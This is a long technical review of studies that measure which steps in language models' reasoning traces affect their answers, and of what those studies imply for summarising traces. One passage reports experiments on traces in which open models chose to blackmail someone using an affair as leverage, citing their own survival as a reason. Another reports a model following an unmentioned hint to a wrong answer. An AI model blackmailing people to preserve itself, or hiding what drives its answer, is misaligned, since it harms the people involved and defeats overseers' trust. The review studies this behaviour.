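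Sentence 13 has the highest counterfactual importance in the trace, though a person reading it would probably pick out sentence 12, which states the exact flaw in the first answer. Accuracy in rollouts was still falling at sentence 12. Bogdan and colleagues list five of the sentences that the model wrote in place of sentence 13. Two of them, which set out to convert the number to decimal or to convert it step by step, led to the correct answer, and the other three led to wrong answers. One of those three began by writing the first digit as 0110, which keeps the leading zero that causes the mistake.

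After sentence 13, the model multiplied each digit by its power of 16 and added the results to get 419,430. This lies between 2¹⁸ (262,144) and 2¹⁹ (524,288), so the number needs 19 bits, an answer the model reached by sentence 41. It then identified the conflict with 20, repeated both calculations, and suggested in sentence 66 that the difference came from leading zeros. It alternated between the two answers for several more sentences, and the rollouts did not all end at 19 until after sentence 73.

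A summary could convey the key decision here without quoting it. The plan is clear from the result in "Converted to decimal, 419,430, which needs 19 bits." But this summary leaves out that the model had first settled on 20, and that in many rollouts it would have kept that answer.

### Effects on later sentences, and attention

A sentence can also affect what the model writes later without changing the answer. To measure this, Bogdan and colleagues compare how often a particular later sentence, or a very similar one, appears in rollouts with and without the earlier sentence.

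In one of the incorrect traces, the model had to work out how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. It got 89 and wrote "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." That sentence raised the chance of each of five later sentences, most of them checks, by 25 to 32 percentage points. One of the five prompted a recount of the hundreds place, but the mistake was in the units place, where the model had counted 48 fours instead of 49. The trace still ended with the wrong answer. Someone who read in a summary that the model had checked its work repeatedly might trust the answer too much.

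Rollouts take a lot of compute, and checking the model's attention takes less. A model has many attention heads, components that weight each earlier token when the model processes a new one. Most heads spread their attention widely, but Bogdan and colleagues found some that focus on a few sentences, which they call receiver heads. To find them, they calculate how much attention each sentence gets from sentences at least four further on, then look for heads where a few sentences get far more than the rest. Mostly the same heads stood out in both halves of the problem set.

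Receiver heads attended most to plans, doubts and self-checks, and little to calculations. That mostly agrees with the rollouts, except that self-checks have fairly low counterfactual importance. The agreement is much weaker for individual sentences: the correlation between the attention a sentence receives from these heads and its effect on later sentences in rollouts averaged 0.22, although it was positive in 18 of the 20 traces. Squaring that average suggests that attention accounts for about 5% of the variation in how sentences rank. Attention might help to choose which sentences to test first, but it would be a poor way to choose which ones to show a user.

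Some evidence suggests that receiver heads contribute to the model's reasoning. Switching off the 512 heads, out of 1,920, that focus most narrowly cut the model's accuracy from 64% to 28%, while switching off 512 others from the same layers cut it to 37%. With 256 heads switched off, the two figures were close, at 49% and 53%. A sentence's position in the trace also affects how much attention it can receive, which makes it harder to compare different kinds of sentence.

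*Hiding in Plain Sight (2026)*, a paper on making traces harder to use for distillation, applied the receiver-head method to a seven-billion-parameter model on MATH and on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Many of the sentences that received the most attention were again plans or reflections on the reasoning. This extends the attention result beyond mathematics, but it doesn't show whether those sentences changed the answer.

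Bogdan and colleagues also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how much this changed the model's predictions for each later sentence. These changes had an average correlation of 0.20 with the effects measured by rollouts, and 0.34 for pairs of sentences fewer than five apart. They acknowledge that blocking attention puts the model in a state that never occurred in training.

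Altering a written step may change how much the model relies on it. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, altered one digit in GPT-OSS-20B's written addition of three-digit numbers. The next number changed to match only 39% of the time on average. But when they made the change inside the model, between layers 5 and 19, the model mostly followed it. Their explanation is that the early layers detect the inconsistency and the model then gets its answer another way. The model might therefore rely on a written step in ordinary use but stop relying on it when someone alters it. Addition this simple may be a special case, because the model can probably do it without writing anything down. Rollouts are less prone to this problem because the model writes all the text itself.

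### The potential of a partial trace

Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, use rollouts to follow a model's chance of success through a whole trace. The four researchers, who work at Apple, define the *potential* of a partial trace as

pot(partial trace) = P(final answer is correct, given the question and the partial trace)

and estimate it as the share of 128 rollouts from that point that reach the correct answer. Unlike counterfactual importance, the potential goes down when a step does harm. It also involves no filter, so a calculation that the model often gets wrong can score highly.

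They divided each trace into 20 chunks and looked for four patterns. An *insight* is a rise in the potential of at least 40 percentage points from one chunk to the next, not counting the last two steps. A *tangent* is a fall of at least 30 points, which can be gradual. A *late spike* means the potential was still below 5% just before the end. A *steady rise* means the potential never falls by more than 10 points between chunks. The table gives the share of traces with each pattern on AIME 2024, counting only traces that ended correctly on problems the model did not always solve. The two Qwen3 models are reasoning models and the others are not.

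| Model | Steady rise | Insight | Late spike | Tangent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 40% | 20% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 62% | 14% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 46% | 6% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 17% | 37% | 5% | 40% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 15% | 55% | 10% | 41% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36% | 36% | 0% | 18% |

Bachmann and colleagues take the insights as a sign that most of the difficulty lies in a few key steps. Between a third and two thirds of the traces on hard competition problems have at least one insight, which is decent evidence for that view on those problems. On the easier MATH problems, the share was between 19% and 30%.

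They also conclude that reasoning models go off on more tangents, but the table doesn't show this clearly. Llama-3.1-70B had tangents in 40% of its traces and Qwen3-32B in only 18%.

The figures for traces with steadily rising potential may be too low. An estimate near 50% from 128 rollouts has a standard error of about four points, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about six. A trace whose true potential stayed level could therefore show a fall of more than ten points somewhere among its 20 chunks by chance.

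Some rises in potential are easy to understand. In one trace, Qwen2.5-7B tried a standard inequality that doesn't give a tight enough bound, and the potential fell sharply. The potential recovered when the model derived that two variables had to be equal, and again when it found the root of a cubic equation. The last rise came from simple arithmetic that this model tends to get wrong, although it had just done harder arithmetic reliably. In another trace, the potential jumped at the word "corresponding", possibly because the word committed the model to giving actual values instead of refining its calculation. A human editor would be very unlikely to choose either the simple arithmetic or the word "corresponding" for a summary.

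Late spikes are mostly lucky guesses. Qwen3-0.6B wrote a long trace that made no progress, then gave the correct answer, 80, and wrote that its reasoning didn't support it. A summariser asked for a clean account of the steps could easily present such a guess as a conclusion.

Coding traces looked more orderly. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the share of traces that rose steadily ranged from 42% to 73% across three small models. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the share was 21% for one small model and 26% for another.

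### Steps that add nothing to the potential

The potential may barely change over much of a trace. Bachmann and colleagues caution that the model may still need those steps, because they may include something like a long multiplication, which the model "can reliably do but also needs to do".

Zhou and colleagues prove that a model's chance of reaching the correct answer, averaged over everything it might write next, equals its current chance. Suppose that chance is 50%. Half the time the model writes step A, which raises the chance to 80%, and half the time it writes step B, which lowers it to 20%, so the average is still 50%. A step's gain is therefore how much better it is than the model's average next step at that point. The multiplication in the theatre trace gains nothing because the model would do it correctly almost every time.

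This also affects how to read the table. In the example, 80% of the traces that end correctly went through step A, so the average potential of the correct traces after the step is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%. Bachmann and colleagues prove that, in general, the potential rises on average among traces that end correctly. Part of that rise comes from selecting only traces that end correctly.

Rollouts are good at finding the points where a trace could have gone another way, but the argument for summaries also requires that the rest of the trace be unnecessary, and rollouts can't show that.

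The evidence on what happens after a model first reaches an answer is similarly mixed. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tracked the model's confidence in possible answers at the end of each step. The model typically moved from passing guesses to a stable answer quite suddenly, often in a single step and well before the trace ended, and later steps left the answer's probability unchanged. Zhou and colleagues found 379 points where their 1.5-billion-parameter model's forced answer was correct, and ran four continuations from each. All four kept the answer at 348 of those points.

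On average, though, continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, with most of the loss coming from a few problems. The hexadecimal trace is another exception, since the model had 19 by sentence 41 but could still have ended with a different answer for another 30 sentences. A summary that stops at the first stable answer will usually describe the outcome correctly. But on problems where the model is prone to abandon a correct answer, the user would most want to know about the later part of the trace.

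### Giving one model another model's trace

Bachmann and colleagues also tested whether part of a strong model's trace helps a weaker model. They gave Qwen3-0.6B the start of Qwen3-32B's traces for AIME 2025 problems and had it continue the reasoning. With as little as 20% of the trace, the smaller model's accuracy rose significantly, and it solved problems it could not solve before. Traces from GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons in a noticeably different style, also helped, though less.

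A second version of the experiment, more relevant to summaries, used the worked solution that Qwen3-235B writes after its trace. The researchers describe this solution as a clean summary of the longer reasoning. They gave parts of it to two Qwen2.5 models that had no training in long reasoning. As before, the models' accuracy improved quickly, and 20% of the solution was enough to make a difference. A much shorter text can evidently keep the useful content of a long trace, at least when the reader is a language model.

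It's less clear what the weaker models got from the text. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that they benefit from insights, as a student would from a hint. But a strong model may reach the answer early in its trace and spend the rest checking, so the first 20% could sometimes include the answer itself. This objection probably applies less to worked solutions, which have far less repetition. These solutions came from a model that had already finished reasoning, though, so they are weak evidence of whether a summariser could pick out the same content from the trace.

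### The first step

If the beginning of a trace can help another model this much, a bad beginning should do harm. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues sampled 64 traces for each of 60 AIME problems from the seven-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They kept the 38 problems that the model solved in some traces but not others. They cut each trace after its first step, had the model answer from that step alone, and counted the step as correct if the answer was correct.

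The full trace ended correctly 79.7% of the time when the first step was correct and 39.7% when it was incorrect. Some of this gap exists because first steps and answers are both better on easy problems, so Liao and colleagues divided the problems by difficulty and found that the gap remained in each group. On the hardest problems, accuracy was 56.7% after a correct first step and 14.0% after an incorrect one. On the easiest, it was 97.2% and 63.9%.

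Liao and colleagues split the traces at words that signal a change of approach, so the "first step" is much longer than a sentence and is often a complete first attempt at the problem. In the hexadecimal trace, it would probably include the whole argument for 20. The result means that models often fail to recover from a bad first attempt. This is a weaker claim than saying that the opening sentence decides the answer.

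To test for cause and effect, the researchers took a correct worked solution, removed the sentences that gave away the answer, and used the rest as the first step. In a second version, they changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. They then added "Alternatively" and let the model continue.

| Model | Accuracy after correct first step | After altered first step | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
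| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 95.4% | 64.4% | 31.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8% | 28.5% | 66.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 100% | 85.8% | 14.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 96.0% | 46.6% | 49.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% | 34.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100% | 74.7% | 25.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 100% | 78.7% | 21.3 |

Every model did worse, but the three largest still reached the correct answer about 75% to 86% of the time. The altered text is unusually persuasive because it is a nearly complete and correct argument with a wrong number at the end, so the experiment probably overstates the harm that an ordinary bad start would do to a large model. The result does agree with von Recum and colleagues' finding that early damage to a trace is worse than late damage.

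*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage? (2026)* reports that changing the first word of a trace, for example to "Let" or "To", can drastically change its structure, length and accuracy on the same question. The paper also found that the choice of strategy in distilled models depends more on irrelevant features of the question's wording than on the structure of the problem. A summary could accurately describe the model's strategy without explaining why the model used it, and the full trace wouldn't explain that either.

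### Decisions, hiring and hints

Mathematics problems have a single correct answer and usually a few routes to it. Macar and colleagues, including two of the *Thought Anchors* researchers as lead authors, instead used rollouts on tasks where the model makes a decision. They took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four open models, three with at least 235 billion parameters, and ran 100 rollouts from each sentence.

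Ordinary counterfactual importance didn't work well here. It gave all kinds of sentence roughly the same score, partly because a removed idea often came back later in the reasoning. The researchers therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer came back, and called the number of attempts this took the sentence's resilience. They then measured importance using only rollouts in which the idea never reappeared.

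With this change, plans again scored higher than other sentences, especially plans in which the model decided to use an affair as leverage. Statements about self-preservation, such as the claim that the model's survival comes before ethics, disappeared after about one to four attempts, and their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003 nats. Macar and colleagues suggest that these statements are mostly rationalisations, but add that tests of the text alone can't show whether self-preservation plays a part inside the model. A summary that gave survival as the model's reason would match the trace but would probably be wrong about the cause.

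The advantage for plans has therefore also appeared in larger models and on a very different task, but only with a stricter measure than the original. All these rollout experiments require restarting a model partway through its own trace, so they use models that anyone can download.

In a hiring task, no single sentence had much effect on the decision. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job, generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé, and grouped similar sentences together. Remarks that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the acceptance rate by up to 7.5 percentage points. Noting that a candidate was bilingual lowered it by 5.9 points for one résumé. Most of the other effects they list were three points or less. "Therefore, the answer is no" came before a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no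 effect, because the earlier text had already determined the answer.

The versions of each résumé differed only in the candidate's name, which was changed to suggest a different ethnicity and gender. The model almost never mentions ethnicity or gender in such traces, but they affected which sentences it wrote. On average, about 78% of the difference in decisions between Black female and White male names came from differences in which sentences the model wrote, although the statistical test was significant for only five of the eight résumés.

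The effect of hints was also spread across many sentences. The researchers gave a 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with a note that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer, and chose 40 traces in which the model gave that answer without mentioning the note. They then added the opening of each trace, one sentence at a time, to a prompt without the note. The more of the trace they added, the more often the model gave the professor's answer, usually with no sharp jump at any one sentence. The hinted traces also contained the word "Wait" 30% less often, so part of the hint's effect was that the model expressed less doubt. A summariser looking for a few consequential steps would find none that stood out in these traces, even though the reasoning as a whole had led the model to the wrong answer.

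### The cost of measuring every step

Rollouts take too much computation for routine use. Running 100 rollouts from each of 144 sentences in a 4,200-token trace would generate about 30 million tokens, roughly 7,200 times the length of the trace, according to the formula Bachmann and colleagues give for their own method. Macar and colleagues say the computation required makes their method better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a model as it runs, though they expect that choosing the starting points more carefully would greatly reduce it. A provider that wanted its summaries to include the steps that affect the answer would need another way to find them.

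## Experiments that shorten the trace and check accuracy

Shortening the whole trace and checking whether the model still gets the right answer takes less work than testing each step. Researchers usually do this to save computation, and they call it compression, a term they use for three different operations.

Researchers shorten the reasoning trace in three ways to see how accuracy changes. The first is to delete steps from a finished trace and have the model answer from the rest, as Zhao and colleagues did with the True-Thinking Score. The second is to stop the model after each block of reasoning, replace the block with a short statement of its outcome, and let the model continue. The third is to train the model to write shorter traces.

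Only deletion and replacement experiments test whether a condensed version of an existing trace keeps what the model needed. If the model can't solve the problem from the condensed text, that text has lost something it needed. Training a model to write less doesn't test this, because the model produces a new trace instead of condensing an old one. Deletion and replacement still give only indirect evidence about summaries for users, because the reader in these tests is the model, while users read a summary after the model has answered.

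### Deleting steps the model can do without

Yu and colleagues choose which steps to delete using the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS). For a single step, this is the probability that the answer is right with the original chain and wrong when a different step takes its place. If the original chain always gives the right answer, it simplifies to

PNS = 1 − P(right answer when the step is replaced)

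They first compare the chain's answer with the known correct one and, if it matches, go through the steps in order. For each step, a model writes an alternative and several continuations, which must differ in meaning from the original step and everything after it. Another model scores each continuation for its logic as well as its answer. If three continuations out of ten pass, the step's PNS is 0.7. They keep the steps whose PNS is above a chosen threshold and remove the rest.

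The table gives the results for traces written by two reasoning models.

| Source of traces | Question set | Average steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | GSM8K | 23.9 → 3.0 | 93.3% → 97.9% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | MATH-500 | 50.3 → 11.0 | 87.6% → 94.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | AIME | 108.7 → 76.7 | 43.3% → 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GSM8K | 6.7 → 3.2 | 99.0% → 99.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MATH-500 | 29.7 → 6.1 | 93.2% → 97.6% |
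| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME | 157.8 → 68.3 | 79.2% → 92.6% |

The procedure removed nearly 80% of the steps on MATH-500 but only 29% and 57% on AIME, so harder problems seem to have a smaller share of removable steps. Qwen-2.5-72B, which was not trained for long reasoning, wrote an average of 12.5 steps for AIME problems, and the procedure removed almost none of them.

The gains in accuracy provide little evidence about summaries, because the procedure uses the correct answer, which a summariser doesn't have. A low PNS means only that the model can reach the right answer another way, so the procedure may delete a step that the original derivation used, such as the multiplication in the theatre trace.

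### Deleting predictable steps

PNS needs several continuations for every step. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Making Slow Thinking Faster*, use a measure that costs almost nothing extra, because the model produces the necessary numbers while it writes. This is entropy, which measures how uncertain the model was about its next token:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each possible token. If the model gives one token 99% and another 1%, the entropy is 0.08 bits. If it is evenly split between two tokens, the entropy is 1 bit. The entropy of a step is the total over its tokens, although Li and colleagues also propose dividing by the number of tokens so that long steps don't score highly just for being long.

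The information a step adds about the answer, given all the other steps, provably can't exceed the step's entropy. Predictable steps have low entropy, but deleting all of them may not be safe, because a model that has to answer at once may still need a predictable result written down. For a set of steps, the limit is the sum of their entropies, so the guarantee gets weaker as more steps are deleted.

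Li and colleagues replaced the lowest-entropy steps with a placeholder, closed the trace and had the model give its final answer. On 50 problems, a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model kept its full accuracy until more than 80% of the steps were replaced. Accuracy began to fall at 40% when they chose the steps at random, and immediately when they replaced the highest-entropy steps first.

They then removed 80% of the steps on other question sets. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell by no more than about two points for any of three models. On AIME 2024, it fell from 63.3% to 56.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 65.5% to 58.6% for a 14-billion-parameter model, but rose slightly for Qwen3-8B. Each of those drops is a difference of two problems, which is weak evidence of a real loss. A run on about 130,000 training problems gives better evidence, and accuracy there fell by between one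 and two points.

However, the low-entropy steps were short, so deleting 80% of the steps removed only 27% to 45% of the tokens on MATH-500 and AIME. This also makes the comparison with random deletion misleading. On the 50 problems, the 80% of steps with the lowest entropy made up about 40% of the tokens. Deleting 40% of steps at random also removes about 40% of the tokens, and random deletion began to reduce accuracy at that point. Choosing steps by entropy may have had no advantage over choosing them at random when the same amount of text was removed.

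*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test that supports this suspicion. The test used six models from three families and compared keeping the highest-entropy sentences with keeping randomly chosen ones, at the same number of tokens. On AIME 2025 and a set of logic puzzles, the highest-entropy sentences did no better than random ones for any model, and usually did worse. When GPT-OSS-20B kept half the text or less on AIME 2025, random selection preserved 78% to 90% of the full trace's accuracy over most of that range, while high-entropy selection preserved 60% to 89%.

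The researchers conclude that the information a model needs is spread across the trace rather than concentrated in a few places that a simple rule can find. Another explanation is that traces repeat their answers. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to mark every candidate answer in reasoning traces. People checked a sample of 100 traces, which had about four candidate answers each. If a trace states the right answer four times, a random half of its sentences has about a 94% chance of including at least one of those statements, which the model can copy. Under either explanation, the result counts against using an easily computed signal such as entropy to find the consequential steps for a summary.

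### Replacing finished blocks with their outcomes

A summary normally restates the reasoning instead of quoting parts of it, so replacing steps with shorter text is closer to summarizing than deleting steps is. Sarwar, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Thoughts for Improved Reasoning and Context Pruning*, split a million traces on mathematics problems into attempts, about seven per trace, with a new attempt starting wherever the model had written a word such as "Wait" or "Hmm". A 70-billion-parameter Llama model then reduced each attempt to its main conclusion, in a sentence or two or an equation. An attempt was typically 689 tokens long and its conclusion 103, or 15% of the length.

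They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama-Nemotron model to write in this format, then trained it further with each attempt hidden once its outcome was complete. During use, the software deletes each attempt as soon as the model has written its outcome, and the model continues from the question and the outcomes so far.

The outcomes include results, such as equations and numbers, but omit derivations, most checks, and details of failed attempts. The theatre trace would split at the word "Wait" into two attempts, with outcomes such as "116 seats" and "only 12 rows have staff seats to subtract, so 120".

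Deleting the attempts lowered average accuracy across seven sets of mathematics questions from 73.6% to 67.2%. Accuracy fell from 91.3% to 86.0% on GSM8K, and from 63.3% to 46.7% on AIME 2024, where the model solved five fewer problems. The same model averaged 71.0% after training on ordinary traces, so the format improved accuracy when the attempts were kept, but deleting them more than cancelled the gain.

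Sarwar and colleagues suggest that some splits fell in the middle of a step and that the Llama model sometimes missed the real conclusion. A provider's summariser could make the same mistakes. They tested deletion on only one model, and better splitting might well reduce the loss of accuracy.

In another respect, the experiment is easier than working from a written summary. The model writes each outcome while it can still read the attempt, and the software keeps the activations it stored for the outcome's words. Those activations can hold information from the deleted text that can't be recovered from the words alone. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection* gives some idea of how much this matters. On AIME 2025, when only the most predictable individual tokens were kept, models needed 20% to 30% of the trace to preserve more than 90% of their accuracy with the original activations, and 50%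 to 70% with the text alone.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Accordion-Thinking*, eliminated the accuracy loss by training models on the results their own summaries led to. They first had DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrite traces as two to six long steps, each followed by a summary of at least 100 tokens, and trained two small models to copy the format. At this stage, deleting the detailed steps lowered average accuracy from 48.5% to 45.7% for one model and from 47.5% to 42.6% for the other.

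They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The model could continue only from its summaries, and earned a reward only if its final answer was right. Afterwards the two models scored 52.7% and 52.1%, compared with 52.2% and 52.0% for versions trained and tested with their full traces. Versions trained with full traces but tested with summaries still lost two to three points.

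So a model can write summaries that keep what it needs, provided it learns which omissions lead to failure. The training may also have changed how the model reasons, for example by teaching it to finish a calculation before summarising, so the result doesn't show that every trace has a good summary. A provider's summariser is usually a separate model working on a finished trace, so its position is closer to that of the models before reinforcement learning. When Yang and colleagues used looser instructions to create the training examples, models often wrote summaries like "I calculated the result" and couldn't continue from them.

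### Training a model to write less

Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ExpThink*, also use reinforcement learning, but they reward short answers directly. During training, they record the length of the shortest correct response to each problem so far. A correct response within 10% of that length earns full credit, a longer correct one earns half, and a wrong one earns nothing. They also adjust the training to favour accuracy on problems the model often fails and brevity on those it usually solves.

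After training, the average number of steps in a trace fell from 218 to 81, while accuracy rose from 50.3% to 52.3%. Words that signal hesitation or a change of direction became 79% less frequent, and "Wait" alone fell by 86%. Traces for the easiest problems in MATH-500 shrank by 80%, and those for the hardest by 65%.

These models evidently didn't have to write such long traces, but the result doesn't show that 137 of the original 218 steps had no effect on the answer. Training changed the model, and the new model may do in one step what the old one could do only after several attempts. The old model might have failed without those 137 steps, and only deleting or replacing them would test that.

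Accuracy may also have risen because the training rewarded correct answers as well as short ones. Bian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not compared their method with ordinary reinforcement learning using the same amount of computation.

### Whether shortening costs more on hard problems

Bian and colleagues vary how much credit a long correct answer gets, which helps separate the effect of brevity from the effect of extra training. The table shows the results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

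| Credit for a long correct answer | Average tokens, AIME 2024 | Accuracy, AIME 2024 | Accuracy, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 12,019 | 27.9% | 81.0% |
| 70% | 7,557 | 35.8% | 84.8% |
| 50% (standard setting) | 5,350 | 28.8% | 82.2% |
| 30% | 2,781 | 16.9% | 70.4% |
| None | 1,510 | 7.9% | 43.6% |

At the standard setting, the model is slightly more accurate on both AIME and MATH-500 than it was before training. Compared with the 70% setting, which shortens the trace less, its accuracy is seven points lower on AIME and less than three points lower on MATH-500.

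Experiments that replaced or deleted parts of the trace had similar but less consistent results. Sarwar and colleagues' model lost 17 points of accuracy on AIME and 5 on GSM8K, but only one on TheoremQA, where it had been right just 55% of the time. In Li and colleagues' experiment, two of the three models lost accuracy on AIME.

Accuracy scores can also hide a loss of reliability on easy problems. Kang, Deng and colleagues trained a small detector to recognise when Qwen3-8B had written a candidate answer, and stopped the reasoning at the first one.

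| Question set | Wrong answers, full trace | Wrong answers, stopped early | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 2.6% | 5.6% | 3.0 |
| AMC | 7.0% | 10.0% | 3.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 17.9% | 22.1% | 4.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 19.8% | 23.1% | 3.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 29.2% | 35.0% | 5.8 |

Accuracy fell by the most points on AIME 2025, but the number of errors there rose by only a fifth. On MATH-500 it more than doubled. Someone who relies on the model for routine work might care more about that increase than about the three-point fall in accuracy. Some of these errors probably occur because the detector can treat an intermediate result as the answer and stop the model too soon.

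### Checks that seldom change the answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues also examined the text after the first candidate answer in unedited traces from eight reasoning models, with 3,427 traces from each. Over 90% of the passages between consecutive candidate answers left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. This later text made up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

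*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports even less benefit from checking after the first answer. This checking corrected only five of DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers, all of them formatting errors. It corrected none of QwQ's wrong answers and changed three right ones to wrong.

Most checks therefore don't affect accuracy, but the problems that need them are hard to predict. Kang, Deng and colleagues trained a second small model to predict this from the question and to allow more reasoning where it predicted a correction. This reduced the average accuracy loss from stopping early only slightly, from 3.8 points to 2.9. A summariser has an easier task because it reads the finished trace and can detect whether the answer changed. It could report a check that left the answer unchanged in a few words and give more space to one that overturned it.

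Studies disagree about whether including checks in training data helps. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pruning Improve Reasoning?*, trained two small models on traces with all the checking steps removed, and average accuracy rose from about 57% to 63% for both. When they removed the reasoning steps and kept the checks, accuracy fell to about 40%. Kang, Deng and colleagues found that including more checks helped. With the same number of training tokens, models trained on traces cut off at the sixth candidate answer were about four points more accurate than models trained on traces cut off at the first. Nearly all of that gain came from better first answers. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues' models trained without checks wrote traces only 6% to 10% shorter than before. Neither study therefore shows that a model can safely skip checking when it answers a question.

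Shortening a model's reasoning can also change behaviour that accuracy doesn't measure. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared original models with versions trained or instructed to reason briefly. Training Qwen3-8B to keep to a length limit raised its accuracy on exam questions in 29 languages from 65.9% to 68.2%, but lowered its rate of safe responses to harmful requests from 68.8% to 58.8%. The same training barely affected a 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses to harmful requests, but reduced the share of unanswerable questions it recognised from 51% to 35%. Other methods did less damage, and some improved safety, so these declines aren't inevitable. A provider avoids the problem if it shortens only the text its users see.

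## What the model's internal activity shows about its steps

Deleting and replacing steps shows how much of a trace a model can do without, but only for traces that researchers have already altered in this way. To choose steps in a new trace, a summariser needs a signal it can read directly, and entropy turned out to be a poor one. The model's activations contain much more information than the probabilities of its words. Bogdan and colleagues used a little of this information to find attention heads that focus on key sentences. More recent studies train probes, small classifiers that read activations, to predict which steps a model needs or what answer it will give.

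### The shortest part of a trace that still works

Nikankin and colleagues search for the core of a trace, which is the shortest selection of steps that still leads to the correct answer and that the model could plausibly have written. They test these two requirements separately.

To test whether the selected steps are sufficient, they give the model the question and those steps, add a phrase such as "So the answer is", and sample five answers. The steps count as sufficient if at least four of the answers are correct.

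To test plausibility, which they call attainability, they use perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to the model. A perplexity of 3 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between three equally likely tokens. The score is

attainability = 1 − (P_selection − P_trace) / (P_answer − P_trace)

where P_selection is the perplexity of the selected steps, P_trace that of the full trace, and P_answer that of the correct answer stated straight after the question. If the full trace has a perplexity of 2, the bare answer 12 and the selection 3, the selection scores 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. It needs at least 0.8 to pass.

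The researchers tested five open models with between 1.5 billion and 20 billion parameters on MATH-500 and on HARP, a larger set of mathematics problems. They kept only problems that the model solved with reasoning and failed at least four times out of five without it. They then deleted every step that revealed the answer, which would probably be steps 7, 8 and 9 in the theatre trace.

The researchers excluded a trace if it no longer led to the correct answer without the steps that state the answer. On HARP, this removed about two thirds of the remaining traces from the three DeepSeek models and one third of those from GPT-OSS-20B. The results therefore cover only traces that still led to the correct answer without those steps. The exclusions also suggest that answer-stating steps may have helped a lot in deletion experiments that kept them.

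Finally, they cut each trace at the earliest point where the steps so far met both requirements. This sufficient prefix averaged between 34% and 64% of the trace, depending on the model and question set. It leaves out most of the checking that comes after the steps needed for the answer.

### Three ways to search for the core

A prefix of 50 steps has more than a quadrillion possible selections, too many to test. Nikankin and colleagues instead delete one step at a time, restoring it if the remaining steps fail either test, and stop when they can't delete any more. The result depends on the order in which they try the steps, so they compared three methods.

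The activation-guided method estimates how much each step influences every later one by calculating how much the probability of the later step's words would change if the numbers representing the earlier step's words changed slightly. It starts from the last step of the prefix and collects the steps that most influence it, then the steps that most influence those, and discards the rest. It then tries to delete the collected steps, beginning with the least influential.

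In the text-guided method, Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the steps, picks out those that don't contribute to the answer, and ranks the rest by importance. The random method skips the first round of discarding and tries every step in random order, which takes considerably more computation.

The table gives the average size of the core as a percentage of the sufficient prefix.

| Model | HARP: activations | HARP: random | HARP: Gemini | MATH-500: activations | MATH-500: random | MATH-500: Gemini |
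|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 23.0 | 26.2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 33.4 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 26.4 | 29.7 | 41.0 | 22.1 | 26.0 | 31.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 27.0 | 29.2 | 41.4 | 23.1 | 24.8 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 28.1 | 32.1 | 40.7 | 27.8 | 30.0 | 41.6 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 26.3 | 24.1 | 35.3 | 18.0 | 21.8 | 34.1 |

The activation-guided cores are 18% to 31% of the prefix, compared with 22% to 33% for the random method and 31% to 43% for Gemini. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 7% to 19% of the whole trace for the activation-guided cores, or about 14 steps out of 100 for the seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. For the traces that passed the filters, this is strong evidence that a short selection of steps can be enough for the model.

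Random deletion did nearly as well, though. The activation-guided method led by only about two to four percentage points in nine of the ten comparisons, and it trailed for OLMo on HARP. Random deletion benefited somewhat from the extra computation and from considering every step, but most of the shortening still seems to come from testing the model after each deletion, whatever the order. A summariser that reads a finished trace does not normally run such a test.

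Gemini's cores were larger than the random ones in all ten comparisons. This may be because Gemini was instructed to identify the steps the derivation uses, whereas a core can pass the sufficiency test with gaps that the model can fill. A person might therefore find Gemini's longer core easier to follow than the shortest one.

### Predicting which steps the model needs

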